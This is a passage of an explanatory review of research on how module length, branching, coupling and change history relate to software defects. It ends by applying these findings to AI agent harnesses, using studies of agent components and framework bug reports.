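| Andersson and Runeson | 1 | 45 | 1,558 | 0.38 | 36% |
| | 2 | 90 | 4,045 | 0.05 | 29% |
| | 3 | 90 | 2,419 | 0.62 | 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 1 | 302 | 5,369 | 0.30 | 26% |
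| | 2 | 179 | 3,563 | 0.23 | 10% |
| | 3 | 216 | 4,025 | 0.06 | 3% |
| | 4 | 71 | 1,523 | 0.37 | 25% |
| | 5 | 71 | 4,037 | 0.08 | 2% |

The correlation between length and defects is positive in all eight data sets of the replications, though barely so in three. Andersson and Runeson concluded that they could neither confirm nor disprove the original finding on size, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues rejected length as a predictor of defects. Both teams asked whether length predicts defects well enough to identify the modules that most need testing, which is a demanding standard. Length explained at most about 40% of the variation in defects. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that longer modules tend to have more defects.

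The last replication may also understate the link between code size and defects, because it included only modules with at least one reported defect, and the modules it left out were probably shorter than average. The link looks somewhat stronger in open-source software. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.4 for the files of Eclipse, a programming tool.

### How testing and use distort the record

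Like any count of failures, a defect count depends on how hard people looked. Suppose two modules each start with 20 defects. Testers examine one thoroughly and find 18, leaving two for customers to find. They hurry through the other and find four, leaving 16. The module with more defects found in testing then has far fewer after release, as in the original study.

Now suppose testers find 80% of the defects in every module, but one module starts with 40 and the other with 10. They find 32 in the first and eight in the second, leaving eight and two after release. The module with more defects found in testing also has more after release, as in the replications. Differences in testing can therefore produce the opposite pattern from differences in the code.

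Fenton's summary favours the testing explanation for the original data, concluding that a high pre-release defect density is more likely to reflect extensive testing than poor quality. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a project from another team's research that also supports this explanation. The 38% of modules that had looked good in testing produced 94% of the defects in the field. The pattern didn't recur in the same developers' next project, which used the same tools, and the researchers attributed the difference to how much reviewing and testing each project received.

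Uneven use has a similar effect, since customers find defects only in the code they run. Andersson and Runeson argued that some modules stay prone to defects throughout their lives because they are more central to a system's architecture. These modules probably also run in almost every test and phone call, which gives testers and customers more chances to find their defects.

The three studies also defined "after release" differently. Andersson and Runeson counted defects from site tests and the first months of operation, while Galinac Grbac and colleagues had data only from site tests. This difference can't explain the low percentages in the last replication, because including defects from operation could only have reduced the number of modules with no defects after release, and so lowered the percentages further.

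Module length may explain part of the gap. Most modules in the original study had between 1,000 and 3,000 lines, while most of Andersson and Runeson's had more than 10,000. A longer module is more likely to have at least one late defect.

None of the three studies had data on testing effort, so none could settle the matter. The problem would be worse in a comparison of agent harnesses, where one harness may have thousands of users reporting bugs and another only its author.

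### The dispute over small modules

In a study published in 1984, Basili and Perricone divided 370 modules of a Fortran project into groups by length. Modules of up to 50 lines had 16 defects per thousand lines, and the density fell with each longer group, to 6.4 in the longest (figures as reported in *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*, Malaiya, 2000). Other researchers found the same decline in software from IBM and Siemens.

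Some studies found that defect density fell and then rose again as modules got longer. Withrow studied 362 modules of military software written in the language Ada. Defect density was 5.4 among the shortest modules, 1.8 among those of 161 to 250 lines, and 8.3 among the longest. This pattern became known as the Goldilocks conjecture, which holds that modules should be neither too small nor too big.

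Hatton gave the conjecture a psychological explanation in 1997. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory. A module that fits in short-term memory is easy to reason about, but a longer one makes the programmer rely on long-term memory, which is more prone to recall errors. A very short module uses short-term memory inefficiently. Hatton put the best length at 200 to 400 lines in any language and argued that breaking programs into small pieces can do harm. Other researchers' estimates of the best length ranged from 25–80 lines to 877 lines, which is a wide range if human memory sets the limit.

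Rosenberg objected that plotting defect density against module length could itself create the pattern, because density is defects divided by length, which puts length on both axes. If every module had exactly two defects, a 100-line module would have a density of 20 defects per thousand lines and a 1,000-line module a density of 2. The curve would fall steeply even though length had no effect on the number of defects.

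El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, developed this objection. They cite a formula for the correlation to expect when length and defects are unrelated. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

*r* ≈ −*v*<sub>s</sub> / √(*v*<sub>s</sub>² + *v*<sub>d</sub>²)

where *v*<sub>s</sub> and *v*<sub>d</sub> are the standard deviations of length and of defects, each divided by its own mean. If the two vary equally in this sense, the correlation between density and length is about −0.71. A researcher who took zero as the benchmark would see a strong effect where there was none.

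They also applied the method to smoking. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of packs smoked per day. But dividing the death rate by the number of packs and plotting the result against packs produces a U-shaped curve, which seems to show that smoking about three-quarters of a pack a day is safest and that the lightest smokers run the greatest risk.

Malaiya replied that Rosenberg's argument assumes the effect it is meant to dismiss, because if the number of defects doesn't depend on length, short modules do have a higher defect density. This is correct, and the falling density curve then describes the code accurately. But the curve adds no information beyond the relation between length and the number of defects, and it makes that relation hard to see. A falling density means only that defects increase less than in proportion to length.

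El-Emam and colleagues then tested whether the chance of a defect starts to rise only above a certain class size. They studied three commercial systems: 83 C++ classes from a telecommunications product, 174 from a communications framework, and 69 Java classes from a word processor. For each class, they knew whether customers had run into at least one defect. A model with a size threshold never fit significantly better than one in which the chance of a defect rises steadily with size, whether they measured size in statements, lines, methods or attributes.

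In the 174-class system, each additional 100 lines roughly tripled the odds that a class had a known defect, but size explained only about 6% of the uncertainty about which classes had one. The test recorded only whether a class had any defects, so it provides little evidence about defect density. The result is evidence against Hatton's memory limit and against the idea that classes below a certain length are safe.

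### Defects grow more slowly than code

It is better to measure directly how the number of defects changes with length. *Theory of relative defect proneness* (Koru, El Emam and colleagues, 2008) did this for ten programs in KOffice, an open-source office suite. The study followed every C++ class through nearly eight years of changes, recording its length after each change and whether the next change fixed a defect. It then estimated how length affected the rate of fixes, using a statistical model that medical researchers use to estimate how a patient's condition affects the risk of death. The study grouped classes by how many fixes they had already had, so that it compared classes with similar histories of fixes.

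The results fit a power law:

*D* = *αs*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *D* is the tendency to have defects, *s* is length and *α* is a constant. If the exponent *β* is 1, doubling the length doubles the defects. If *β* is between 0 and 1, defects increase more slowly than length. The estimates of *β* for the ten programs ranged from 0.41 to 0.84, so a class twice as long had between 1.3 and 1.8 times the rate of fixes. The estimate was significantly below 1 in nine programs, and the evidence was weaker in the tenth.

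Koru and colleagues found that, in an IBM database system, a reviewer with time for about a fifth of the code would cover more than four times as many defects by starting with the shortest classes instead of the longest. This assumes that reviewing time depends only on code length and that all defects are equally easy to spot.

The study counted fixes, which it identified by searching developers' notes for words such as "bug", so it missed any defect that nobody fixed. It also had no data on testing or on programmers' skill. If developers tested long classes more thoroughly before adding them to the shared code, those classes would have needed fewer later fixes for their length.

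Syer, Nagappan and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, reproduced the KOffice results but found that no single exponent fit Chrome, Eclipse, Firefox or NetBeans, which are much larger. They also traced defects to the changes that introduced them, which is more relevant to developers than the date of the fix. Among the shortest files, the exponent was between 1.6 and 1.8, so defect density rose with length. Above a boundary of between 35 and 116 lines, depending on the project, density fell. Medium-sized files therefore had the highest density, the opposite of what the Goldilocks conjecture predicts.

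Syer and colleagues concluded that the KOffice result doesn't generalize. But they agreed with Koru and colleagues about longer files, and most files are in that range. The median file had 279 lines in Eclipse and 1,341 in Firefox.

One possible reason for the slower growth goes back to Basili and Perricone. Some defects arise where modules meet, for example when one module makes a wrong assumption about what another will send it. If every module has about the same number of these, they weigh more heavily in short ones. Malaiya turned the idea into a formula for defect density:

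density = *a*/*s* + *b* + *cs*

The first term is the fixed number of interface defects per module, divided by the module's length. The second is a constant defect rate per line. The third accounts for instructions in the same module interfering with each other, which becomes more likely as the module grows.

This may explain why some studies show no decline. Fenton and Ohlsson had very few modules under 500 lines, and in longer modules the first term is too small to notice. The third term, which makes density rise again in long modules, remains doubtful. Withrow found such a rise, but the data from KOffice, Chrome and the other large projects show none.

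### A worked example

Suppose that the number of defects follows the power law with an exponent of 0.7, a value within the KOffice range, and that a module of 10,000 lines has 100 defects.

| Length of module | Expected defects | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 lines | about 20 | about 20 |
| 100 lines | about 4 | about 40 |

Code that is 100 times smaller has about 25 times fewer defects (100<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 25), so its defect density is about four times higher (100 / 25 = 4). The total usually matters more than the density to people affected by the defects, provided the shorter code does the job.

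The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.41, the short module would have about one-seventh as many defects and 15 times the defect density. With 0.84, it would have one forty-eighth as many defects and twice the density.

Under the same formula, cutting a module's length by 10% lowers the expected number of defects by about 7%. But splitting a module into two equal halves raises the expected total by about 23%, because each half has 2<sup>−0.7</sup>, or about 62%, of the original module's expected defects. With the other exponents from KOffice, the increase would be between about 12% and 50%.

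Malaiya's formula suggests why splitting a module might add defects. Its fit to Basili and Perricone's data implies about 0.22 interface defects per module plus 7.8 defects per thousand lines. A 50-line module would then have about 0.61 defects, while two 25-line modules would have about 0.83 in total, because the split creates a second set of connections to get wrong.

"Simple" often means both less code and smaller pieces, but in these figures the two have opposite relationships with defects. Replacing a large harness with a short script removes code, while reorganizing the same harness into dozens of tiny files only divides it and may add defects, even though each file becomes easier to read.

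The exponent in the splitting result describes modules that developers had already divided in ways that made sense to them, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if they stopped dividing code that way. According to the formula, a whole program in one module would have half as many defects as ten equal modules with the same code, but no study here tested that.

### From modules to whole systems

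The power law describes modules within one program, written by the same community of developers under similar rules. Two agent harnesses are separate programs with different authors, users and purposes, so the exponent may not apply to them.

Shah and Morisio (2012), in *The Impact of Module Attributes on Project Defect Density*, compared 54 whole projects written by companies, open-source communities and students, counting only defects found after release. In each category, the larger projects had a lower average defect density.

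| Type of project | Average lines, small projects | Defects per thousand lines | Average lines, large projects | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 4,350 | 4.55 | 40,984 | 1.2 |
| Open-source | 28,639 | 6.15 | 285,061 | 1.22 |
| Company | 12,240 | 4.67 | 437,029 | 1.6 |

Multiplying the averages gives rough totals. Among company projects, the large ones had about 36 times as much code as the small ones and about 12 times as many defects. Among open-source projects, the large ones had ten times the code but only twice the defects. Larger systems, like larger modules, therefore seem to have more defects in total but fewer per line.

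However, these comparisons rest on only three large student projects, four large open-source ones and six from companies. Shah and Morisio found that small projects had a higher proportion of very short modules, which may raise their defect density. They also note that developers tend to take large projects more seriously and test them more thoroughly. A project that has reached 400,000 lines has usually had many of its defects fixed over the years, which a new project of 12,000 lines hasn't had time for.

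These studies also don't show that length causes defects, because the researchers all observed existing code and none of them shortened a program and counted its defects again. A hard problem could cause both, since it often takes more code and gives programmers more opportunities to make mistakes. In that case, the effect of shortening a program would depend on how the developer did it. Dropping a difficult feature would remove its defects, but squeezing the same logic into fewer lines might remove none and make the existing ones harder to find.

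## Complexity measures once size is held fixed

Developers can also simplify code without shortening it much, by removing branches or by reducing coupling, so that each part depends on fewer others. Raw counts can't show whether such code has fewer defects, because length confounds them. When researchers adjust for length, most of the apparent link between branching and defects disappears, while the link between coupling and defects weakens somewhat less. A module's history of changes predicts defects better than its length does.

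### Counting branches and connections

This function comes from an imaginary harness. It decides what to do with a shell command that the model has requested.

```python
def run_command(cmd):
    if is_forbidden(cmd):
        return "refused"
    if is_risky(cmd):
        if not ask_user(cmd):
            return "declined"
    output = run_in_sandbox(cmd)
    write_log(cmd, output)
    return output
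```

Its three "if" statements give it a cyclomatic complexity of four. The four paths are to refuse a forbidden command, run a safe one, run a risky one the user approves, and drop a risky one the user declines.

A simple measure of coupling is fan-out, the number of other functions that a function calls. Here it is five. Fan-in is the number of functions that call a given function. Many programs group functions into classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it (their methods). A common measure for classes is "coupling between objects", the number of other classes that a class uses or that use it.

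Cyclomatic complexity tracks length because each branch adds lines, one for the condition and at least one for the result. A programmer can write 100 lines without a branch, but differences in branching tend to average out over a large module. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 1998) reports a correlation of 0.97 between lines of code and cyclomatic complexity across the modules of a telephone switching system, so the two are almost the same measurement at that level. Coupling depends less on length, since even a short function can call many others.

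### What happened when El Emam controlled for size

By the late 1990s, several studies had reported that classes with more methods or more coupling were more likely to have defects. Almost all of them tested one measure at a time and ignored class length. El Emam and colleagues repeated this analysis on 174 classes from a C++ framework for telecommunications software, written by 14 programmers, then added class length to the model.

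Users of the framework had reported failures that were traced to 192 defects in 70 of the classes. For each measure, the study estimated the factor by which the odds of a class having at least one such defect changed when the measure rose by one standard deviation. It first ignored class length, then held it fixed. A factor of 1 means no change.

| What the measure counts in a class | Correlation with length | Change in odds, ignoring length | Change in odds, length held fixed |
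|---|---|---|---|
| Total cyclomatic complexity of its methods | 0.88 | ×1.74 | ×0.80 |
| Methods it contains or calls directly | 0.88 | ×1.84 | ×0.73 |
| Methods it adds to those it inherits | 0.86 | ×1.98 | ×0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | ×1.39 | ×1.02 |
| Pairs of methods that share no data | 0.24 | ×1.33 | ×1.11 |

After adjusting for length, none of the five measures had a statistically significant association with defects. Length was significant in every case, multiplying the odds of defects by 1.9 to 2.8. Two other measures, depth of inheritance and average number of parameters per method, showed no association even before adjusting for length.

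The result for coupling is the most convincing. Total cyclomatic complexity is so closely related to length in these data that the analysis could barely separate their effects, and it could easily have missed a modest effect of branching. Coupling was much less closely related to length, yet its apparent effect shrank from 39% to 2%. The result also doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the code. In the 159 classes where the researchers could identify the main developer, adding the developer to the model changed nothing important.

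El Emam and colleagues kept the same conclusion in the journal version, published in 2001. Herraiz and Hassan later reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of open-source software. They found that in C files other than header files, complexity measures added no information beyond lines of code.

El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes from a real-time telecommunications system. Several design measures were still associated with the number of defects after they controlled for length. These included how many states a class could be in, how many events it responded to, and how often it read or wrote data. This fits Sha's idea that the complexity that matters is the number of states somebody has to check, although 32 classes is a very small sample.

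### Does length come first?

A confounder must influence the variable whose effect is being studied. Age can confound a study of coffee and heart disease because age may affect how much coffee people drink, while coffee doesn't affect their age. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that class size fails this condition. Developers can measure many properties of a design, such as which classes will use which others, before anyone has written the lines of code that determine class size.

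Suppose a designer decides that a class must work with ten other classes. The programmer then writes code to call each of them, which makes the class longer, and some of the added lines contain mistakes. Length is then a mediator, a step through which coupling leads to defects. Holding length fixed would therefore hide most of the harm that coupling does. Evanco also argued that adding size to defect models can make them internally inconsistent.

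The objection is sound when the design comes first, but length can also lead to complexity. A class that handles a big job needs many lines, and those lines will include branches and calls to other classes. Influence probably runs both ways in most programs. Controlling for size therefore leaves the association between complexity and defects that is separate from length. A developer choosing between two designs of equal length needs that figure, but someone deciding whether to add a feature needs the total effect, including the extra lines.

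Mediation analysis splits the total association between a measure and defects into an indirect part that runs through length and a direct part that doesn't. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues applied it to 23 Java systems with about 11,400 classes and 6,600 defects in *Does class size matter?* (2021).

In Xerces, a program for reading XML files, the total association between coupling and the number of defects was 0.101 on the study's scale. With length held fixed, 0.038 of it remained, or more than a third. For a measure based on a class's methods, the total was 0.074, but only 0.010 remained with length held fixed, and that could easily have been chance.

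Tahir and colleagues counted length as a mediator only if the total, direct and indirect associations were all statistically significant. Coupling between objects met this test in 13 of the 23 systems, so in at least those 13 it was still associated with defects after controlling for size. If coupling had no direct association with defects, we would expect about one of the 23 systems to show a significant one by chance at the 5% level. Fan-out met the test in ten systems and the measure based on methods in only two. When the outcome was whether a class had any defects, coupling again met the test in 13 systems, but fan-out did so in only five.

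Tahir and colleagues conclude that the effect of size is inconsistent and that researchers should control for it only in systems where a test finds it. This overstates their disagreement with El Emam. In Mylyn, a tool for managing programming tasks, the number of methods that a class contains or calls had a total association of 0.00168 with defects. The indirect part, through length, was 0.00171 and the direct part was almost zero, so length accounted for the whole association. El Emam found the same pattern, which statisticians call complete mediation. But Tahir and colleagues recorded no mediation by size because the direct part wasn't significant.

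Their data therefore support El Emam on most measures but not on coupling. They don't settle Evanco's objection, because splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts is valid only if complexity affects length. If length affects complexity instead, the same calculation gives the same numbers, but the "indirect" part is confounding.

### Change history

Graves and colleagues tested whether a module's history predicts its defects better than its current structure does. They studied 80 modules totaling about 1.5 million lines, which a few hundred developers had changed roughly 130,000 times. They used only information available at the end of March 1994 to predict how many defects would turn up in each module over the next two years.

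The table compares the errors of their models, so lower numbers are better. The models based on length or changes also allow for differences in how the two organizations that maintained the software counted defects.

| Information used | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None (the same prediction for every module) | 3,109 |
| Length | 1,271 |
| Number of past changes | 985 |
| Defects in the previous two years | 757 |
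| Number of past changes and average age of the code | 697 |
| Number of past changes, age and length | 696 |
| Every past change, weighted by its size and how recent it was | 631 |

A module's length is a useful predictor of defects on its own, but it adds almost nothing once the model includes the number of past changes and their average age. In simulated data where length had no effect of its own, adding it improved the predictions by more than it did in the real data 86% of the time. The expected number of defects was roughly proportional to the number of past changes. If two modules had the same number of changes but one module's changes were a year older on average, that module had about a third fewer defects.

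The study also found no relationship between how complex a module was for its length and whether it had more defects than the model predicted. Knowing how many developers had worked on a module, or how many other modules tended to change along with it, did not improve the predictions either.

Some of the past changes were bug fixes, so the number of changes is partly a count of old defects. The data also had no record of how thoroughly testers had examined each module, and only about 15% of the defects came from reports in the field. The ranking of the models is still plausible, because each change can introduce a mistake, while old code that people keep using has had many of its mistakes removed.

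Agent harnesses change quickly, so their rate of change matters when comparing them. A small harness that its author rewrites every month could acquire new defects faster than a large one that has barely changed in a year, and a line count taken on one day wouldn't show that difference.

### Coupling across the architecture

Graves and colleagues measured connections between modules by which ones changed together, and suggested that measures based on the code's logical structure might do better. Sturtevant's MIT doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), used structural measures of this kind.

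The method follows chains of dependency. If file A uses B and B uses C, then a change to C can affect A, even though A doesn't use C directly. Files in the core belong to a large group in which every file depends on every other, directly or through a chain. Peripheral files have few connections in either direction. Control files depend on many others, but few depend on them.

*The Cost of Architectural Complexity*, a newsletter summary of the thesis, reports that core files had 3.4 times as many defects as peripheral files, and control files had 2.4 times as many. Files with high cyclomatic complexity had 2.1 times as many bug fixes as those with low complexity. The summary also reports that architectural differences could account for threefold differences in defect density, so longer files alone don't explain the pattern.

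*Technical debt and system architecture* (MacCormack and Sturtevant, 2016) compared two systems of similar size, one with a clear hierarchy and the other with a large core. In both, the tightly coupled components needed more defect-related work than the loosely coupled ones.

This is better evidence for simplicity than the studies of branching, but it concerns loose coupling, which is a different kind of simplicity. A harness with many parts can be loosely coupled if each part does its job without affecting the rest, while a short script is tightly coupled if every function reads and writes the same data. Central code also gets more use, as in the telephone systems, and that may explain part of the difference.

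### No measure works everywhere

Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006), in *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, looked for a measure that would work across projects. They studied five Microsoft products, including parts of the Internet Explorer 6 browser and the DirectX graphics library. For each module, they counted the defects that customers ran into in the first six months after release and that Microsoft later fixed. The table gives the correlations of three measures with those defects, with the products labeled only by letter.

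| Total per module | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Coupling between classes | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.38 |

In each product, lines of code and cyclomatic complexity again had almost the same correlation with defects. Both predicted defects well in product C and poorly in product A, where coupling was a much better predictor. In product D, almost no measure correlated with defects. No measure the researchers tried correlated significantly with defects in all five products.

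Nagappan and colleagues had more success with formulas that combined several measures and were fitted to a product's own record of defects. But a formula fitted to one product rarely worked on another. Only four of the 20 possible pairings gave a significant correlation between predicted and actual defects. The researchers advise developers to validate complexity measures on their own project before using them. A new agent harness has little history to validate them on, so a good complexity score is weak evidence of how often it will fail.

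More elaborate models haven't predicted defects much better than module length does. Researchers have proposed many models that predict defects in one project from data on others, often using machine learning. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018) compared these models with two rules that use only module length. One rule ranks the longest modules first because they are the most likely to have a defect, and the other ranks the shortest first because they have more defects per line. These rules did as well as most of the published models, and sometimes better.

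Any complexity measure should therefore at least predict defects better than a line count does. Length may still be a poor predictor, since the elaborate models may also be poor.

### Security vulnerabilities

Vulnerabilities are rarer than ordinary defects, and normal use seldom reveals them, so they might follow a different pattern. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) examined 28 measures of complexity, past changes and developer activity in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat's operating system. In both projects, 24 of the measures differed between files with known vulnerabilities and other files.

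Models that combined all three kinds of measure flagged over 80% of the vulnerable files (their recall), but they also wrongly flagged up to a quarter of the other files. Precision, the share of flagged files that are vulnerable, depends heavily on how rare vulnerabilities are. In a project with 10,000 files, 300 of them vulnerable, a model with 80% recall that wrongly flags 25% of the rest would flag 240 vulnerable files and 2,425 others. Its precision would be 9%, so a reviewer would check about 11 flagged files to find each vulnerable one.

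Size seems to matter here too. The models cut the number of files to inspect by over 71% compared with random selection, but the number of lines by only a little over 28%, so the flagged files must have been much longer than average. Because the best models also used change history and developer activity, their success doesn't show that branching or coupling makes code of a given length less secure.

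### Would simplifying the code help?

Sturtevant proposes that complex architecture causes bugs. The evidence so far is consistent with this, but like the studies of length, it comes from existing code. Difficult features could cause both the complexity and the bugs.

Product D in the Microsoft study comes closest to a test. Its team routinely used complexity measures to find complicated code and restructure it. Complexity no longer predicted which modules would have defects, and the defects were spread more evenly than in products B and C. Restructuring could have produced this pattern by removing the extra defects from the complicated modules, or by making the modules more alike without making them better. The study doesn't report whether product D had fewer defects overall.

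Experiments can separate cause from correlation, and El Emam and colleagues describe several in which programmers modified equivalent versions of the same program. In one, a C++ program with three levels of inheritance, where classes build on other classes, took less time to change than a version with none. A program with five levels took longer than a flat one, though the difference could have been due to chance. In two later experiments in Java, inheritance mostly slowed programmers down. The researchers who ran them concluded that the number of methods a programmer had to trace to make the change mattered, rather than depth itself.

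These experiments measured time, so they don't show how many defects each version would have had. But they suggest why simple counts work so poorly. The difficulty of a change depends on how much of the code somebody has to understand to make it, and that varies from task to task.

"Simplifying" can also mean very different changes to the same code. A developer could lower the complexity of the `run_command` function above in at least three ways:

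- Move the approval step into a helper function. The complexity of `run_command` falls from four to three, but the total for the two functions rises to five.
- Replace the "if" statements with a table that lists what to do with each kind of command. The function's complexity falls to one, but the same decisions are now in the table, where a mistake does just as much harm.
- Delete the approval step. Complexity falls to two, and there is less code to get wrong, but the agent now runs risky commands that the user would have declined.

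A developer can't use a correlation between complexity and defects to choose among these options. The last would probably have the lowest defect count even if the agent did more damage, because the remaining code could be flawless.

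## Defect studies of agent code

Developers write part of an agent's logic as plain-language prompts, so findings about ordinary software may not apply to agents. Xu and colleagues tested this with HECATE, a tool that measures an agent's prompts as well as its code. Branching in the code again predicted almost nothing beyond what length did. Some other kinds of complexity, including conditional rules in prompts, were associated with more maintenance work. Three studies of reported bugs found that many arise where an agent interacts with a model, a library or a configuration setting, and small harnesses have those interactions too.

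### How HECATE works

The study covers 118 components from 18 open-source repositories, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and SWE-agent. A component is a piece of code, typically a class, that connects a prompt to tools. The median component has 200 lines and the longest has 1,902, so the study compares parts of agents rather than whole harnesses.

HECATE computed 52 candidate measures for each component from its source files, without running the code. Eleven were established code measures, and 41 were new or adapted. Xu and colleagues then took three outcomes from each component's change history: the number of its elements that developers had fixed at least twice, the number of calendar months in which anyone had changed it, and the number of people who had changed it.

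These outcomes don't directly measure failures in use. A component can give wrong answers for months without anyone fixing it, and a reliable component in a popular project can attract many authors who add features. Repeated fixes are the closest measure of defects, but half the components had none.

The study used partial rank correlation to remove the effect of length. A measure passed only if its correlation was statistically significant for all three outcomes, which with 118 components means at least 0.18 in either direction. The study needed a rule like this because 52 measures and three outcomes make 156 tests, and about eight of those would be significant by chance. But the rule is weaker than it looks, because the three outcomes are not independent. Older components tend to have more repeated fixes, more active months and more authors.

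### The measures that passed

The table lists the ten measures that passed and, for comparison, cyclomatic complexity, which failed. An attribute is a named value that a component stores. A memory attribute is one whose name contains a word such as "memory", "history" or "cache".

| What the measure counts in a component | Average correlation, ignoring length | Average, length held fixed | Repeated fixes only, length held fixed |
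|---|---|---|---|
| Memory attributes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Places that call the model | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Attributes used while running | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Functions it contains or calls directly | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Channels that insert values into prompts | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Share of prompt instructions that are conditional | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Code tokens | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
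| Code tokens, weighted by vocabulary | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Prompt templates | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt rules with several conditions | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (failed) | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Cyclomatic complexity lost most of its correlation after controlling for length, as El Emam and colleagues had found in ordinary software. Its correlation with repeated fixes was still 0.19, which just reaches the cut-off, so branching may be slightly linked to recurring bugs.

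Components that call the model from more places tended to need more maintenance. This association was no weaker among components of the same length, which can contain one such call or eight.

The result for memory fits Sha's idea that complexity depends on how many states somebody has to check, but the results for closely related measures do not. Attributes that a component uses while running had an average correlation of 0.33, but the figure was −0.20 for attributes it declares when it starts and −0.12 for values that the code both reads and changes. If stored state made components hard to maintain, all three correlations should be positive.

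The results for coupling also differed from those for older software. The number of functions a component contains or calls passed here, but the equivalent measure failed in the telecommunications classes El Emam studied. Coupling between classes held up in more than half of the Java systems that Tahir and colleagues studied, but HECATE's version, which counts distinct imports, averaged only 0.03.

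Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20 components from six other repositories. The correlations for attributes used at runtime (0.44) and memory attributes (0.40) were similar to or higher than before, but both fall short of the roughly 0.46 needed for significance with so few components. They do not list the number of model calls among the measures that replicated. Newer frameworks such as CrewAI wrap model calls in their own functions, so a tool that searches for familiar call patterns misses them.

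The analysis controls for length but not for age. Older components have had more time to accumulate fixes and authors, as well as memory stores and prompt templates. Age could therefore produce these correlations even if the extra features caused no defects.

### Rules that code measures miss

Code measures miss decisions like those in the gpt-pilot prompt because they treat a prompt as one piece of text, like a file name.

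The `run_command` function in the previous section asks the user before it runs a risky command. Suppose a developer replaces that step with a sentence in the prompt: "If a command could delete files, ask the user first." The function's cyclomatic complexity falls from four to two, just as it would if the developer had removed the safeguard. The system still has to decide whether to ask, but that decision now depends on the model, which may fail to follow the instruction or misclassify the command.

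HECATE splits each prompt into instructions and counts those with words such as "if", "when" or "unless". The MetaGPT component with 12 model calls has 26 instructions, seven of which (27%) are conditional. Its code has another 57 branches.

Across all components, the conditional share of the prompt had an average correlation of 0.27 with the three outcomes, compared with 0.06 for branches in code. The correlation stayed at 0.27 when Xu and colleagues also held the number of attributes fixed, so the conditional share isn't just a proxy for complicated code. A developer who shortens a harness by moving its rules into prompts may therefore improve every code measure but still have much of the same maintenance work.

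### Error handling, constraints and output schemas

Some of the parts that a minimalist might cut were associated with less maintenance work, or made no clear difference to it. A schema here is a template that the model's output must follow. Figures in bold reach the cut-off of 0.18.

| What the measure counts in a component | Repeated fixes | Active months | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-handling blocks | −0.15 | **−0.18** | −0.13 |
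| Constraints in prompts ("must", "never", "always") | **−0.18** | **−0.21** | −0.11 |
| Depth of output schemas | **−0.25** | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Calls that trim or compress the context | −0.01 | **−0.23** | **−0.18** |
| Calls that isolate execution, such as a sandbox | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Tools defined | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

None of the negative results in the table meets the study's own requirement of significance for all three outcomes. Xu and colleagues still interpret them as a sign that explicit constraints and structured outputs make components easier to maintain.

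There are other explanations. Among components of the same length, those with more error handling have less room for other logic, which may be what needs fixing. Error handling can also catch an error and discard it, so the failure continues but nobody sees a reason to fix it.

The results for prompts also depend partly on wording. "Never delete a file without approval" counts as a constraint, while "If you need to delete a file, ask for approval" counts as a conditional rule. Constraints were associated with less maintenance and conditional rules with more, but these two sentences express the same policy, so there is little reason to expect that rephrasing one as the other would improve an agent.

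Still, these data give no support to the idea that error handling, context management or isolation makes a component harder to maintain.

### What goes wrong in agent code

Bug reports contain more detail about the defects themselves than HECATE does. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classified 409 fixed bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents that developers build, mostly with such frameworks. Its largest source was 951 posts on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

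In the table, an API is the interface through which one program calls another, and serialization converts data into a form that a program can store or send.

| Study | Sample behind the figures | Main causes | Where the bugs gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed framework bugs | Ordinary programming mistakes (52%), agent-specific faults (22%), documentation (12%), dependencies and environment (11%) | Model integration (25%), orchestration (20%), tools and code execution (15%) |
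| Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 of the bug reports for causes, all 5,669 for location | Misconfiguration (19%), misuse of an API (14%), incompatible API changes (12%), serialization (11%) | The stage in which an agent reasons, calls tools and carries out tasks (92%) |
| Islam and colleagues | 951 Stack Overflow posts | Incorrect control flow (14%), missing or conflicting software packages (14%), limitations of an API or library (11%) | The agent's core (57%), followed by its tools |

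The 92% figure is less informative than it looks, because that stage covers almost everything an agent does once it has started.

Many of these bugs support the case for fewer dependencies. Islam and colleagues traced 62% of API bugs to missing or conflicting packages, a common problem when libraries change quickly. The LlamaIndex framework released more than 140 versions in 2024. A developer who calls the model directly, as Anthropic advises, has fewer packages to keep compatible.

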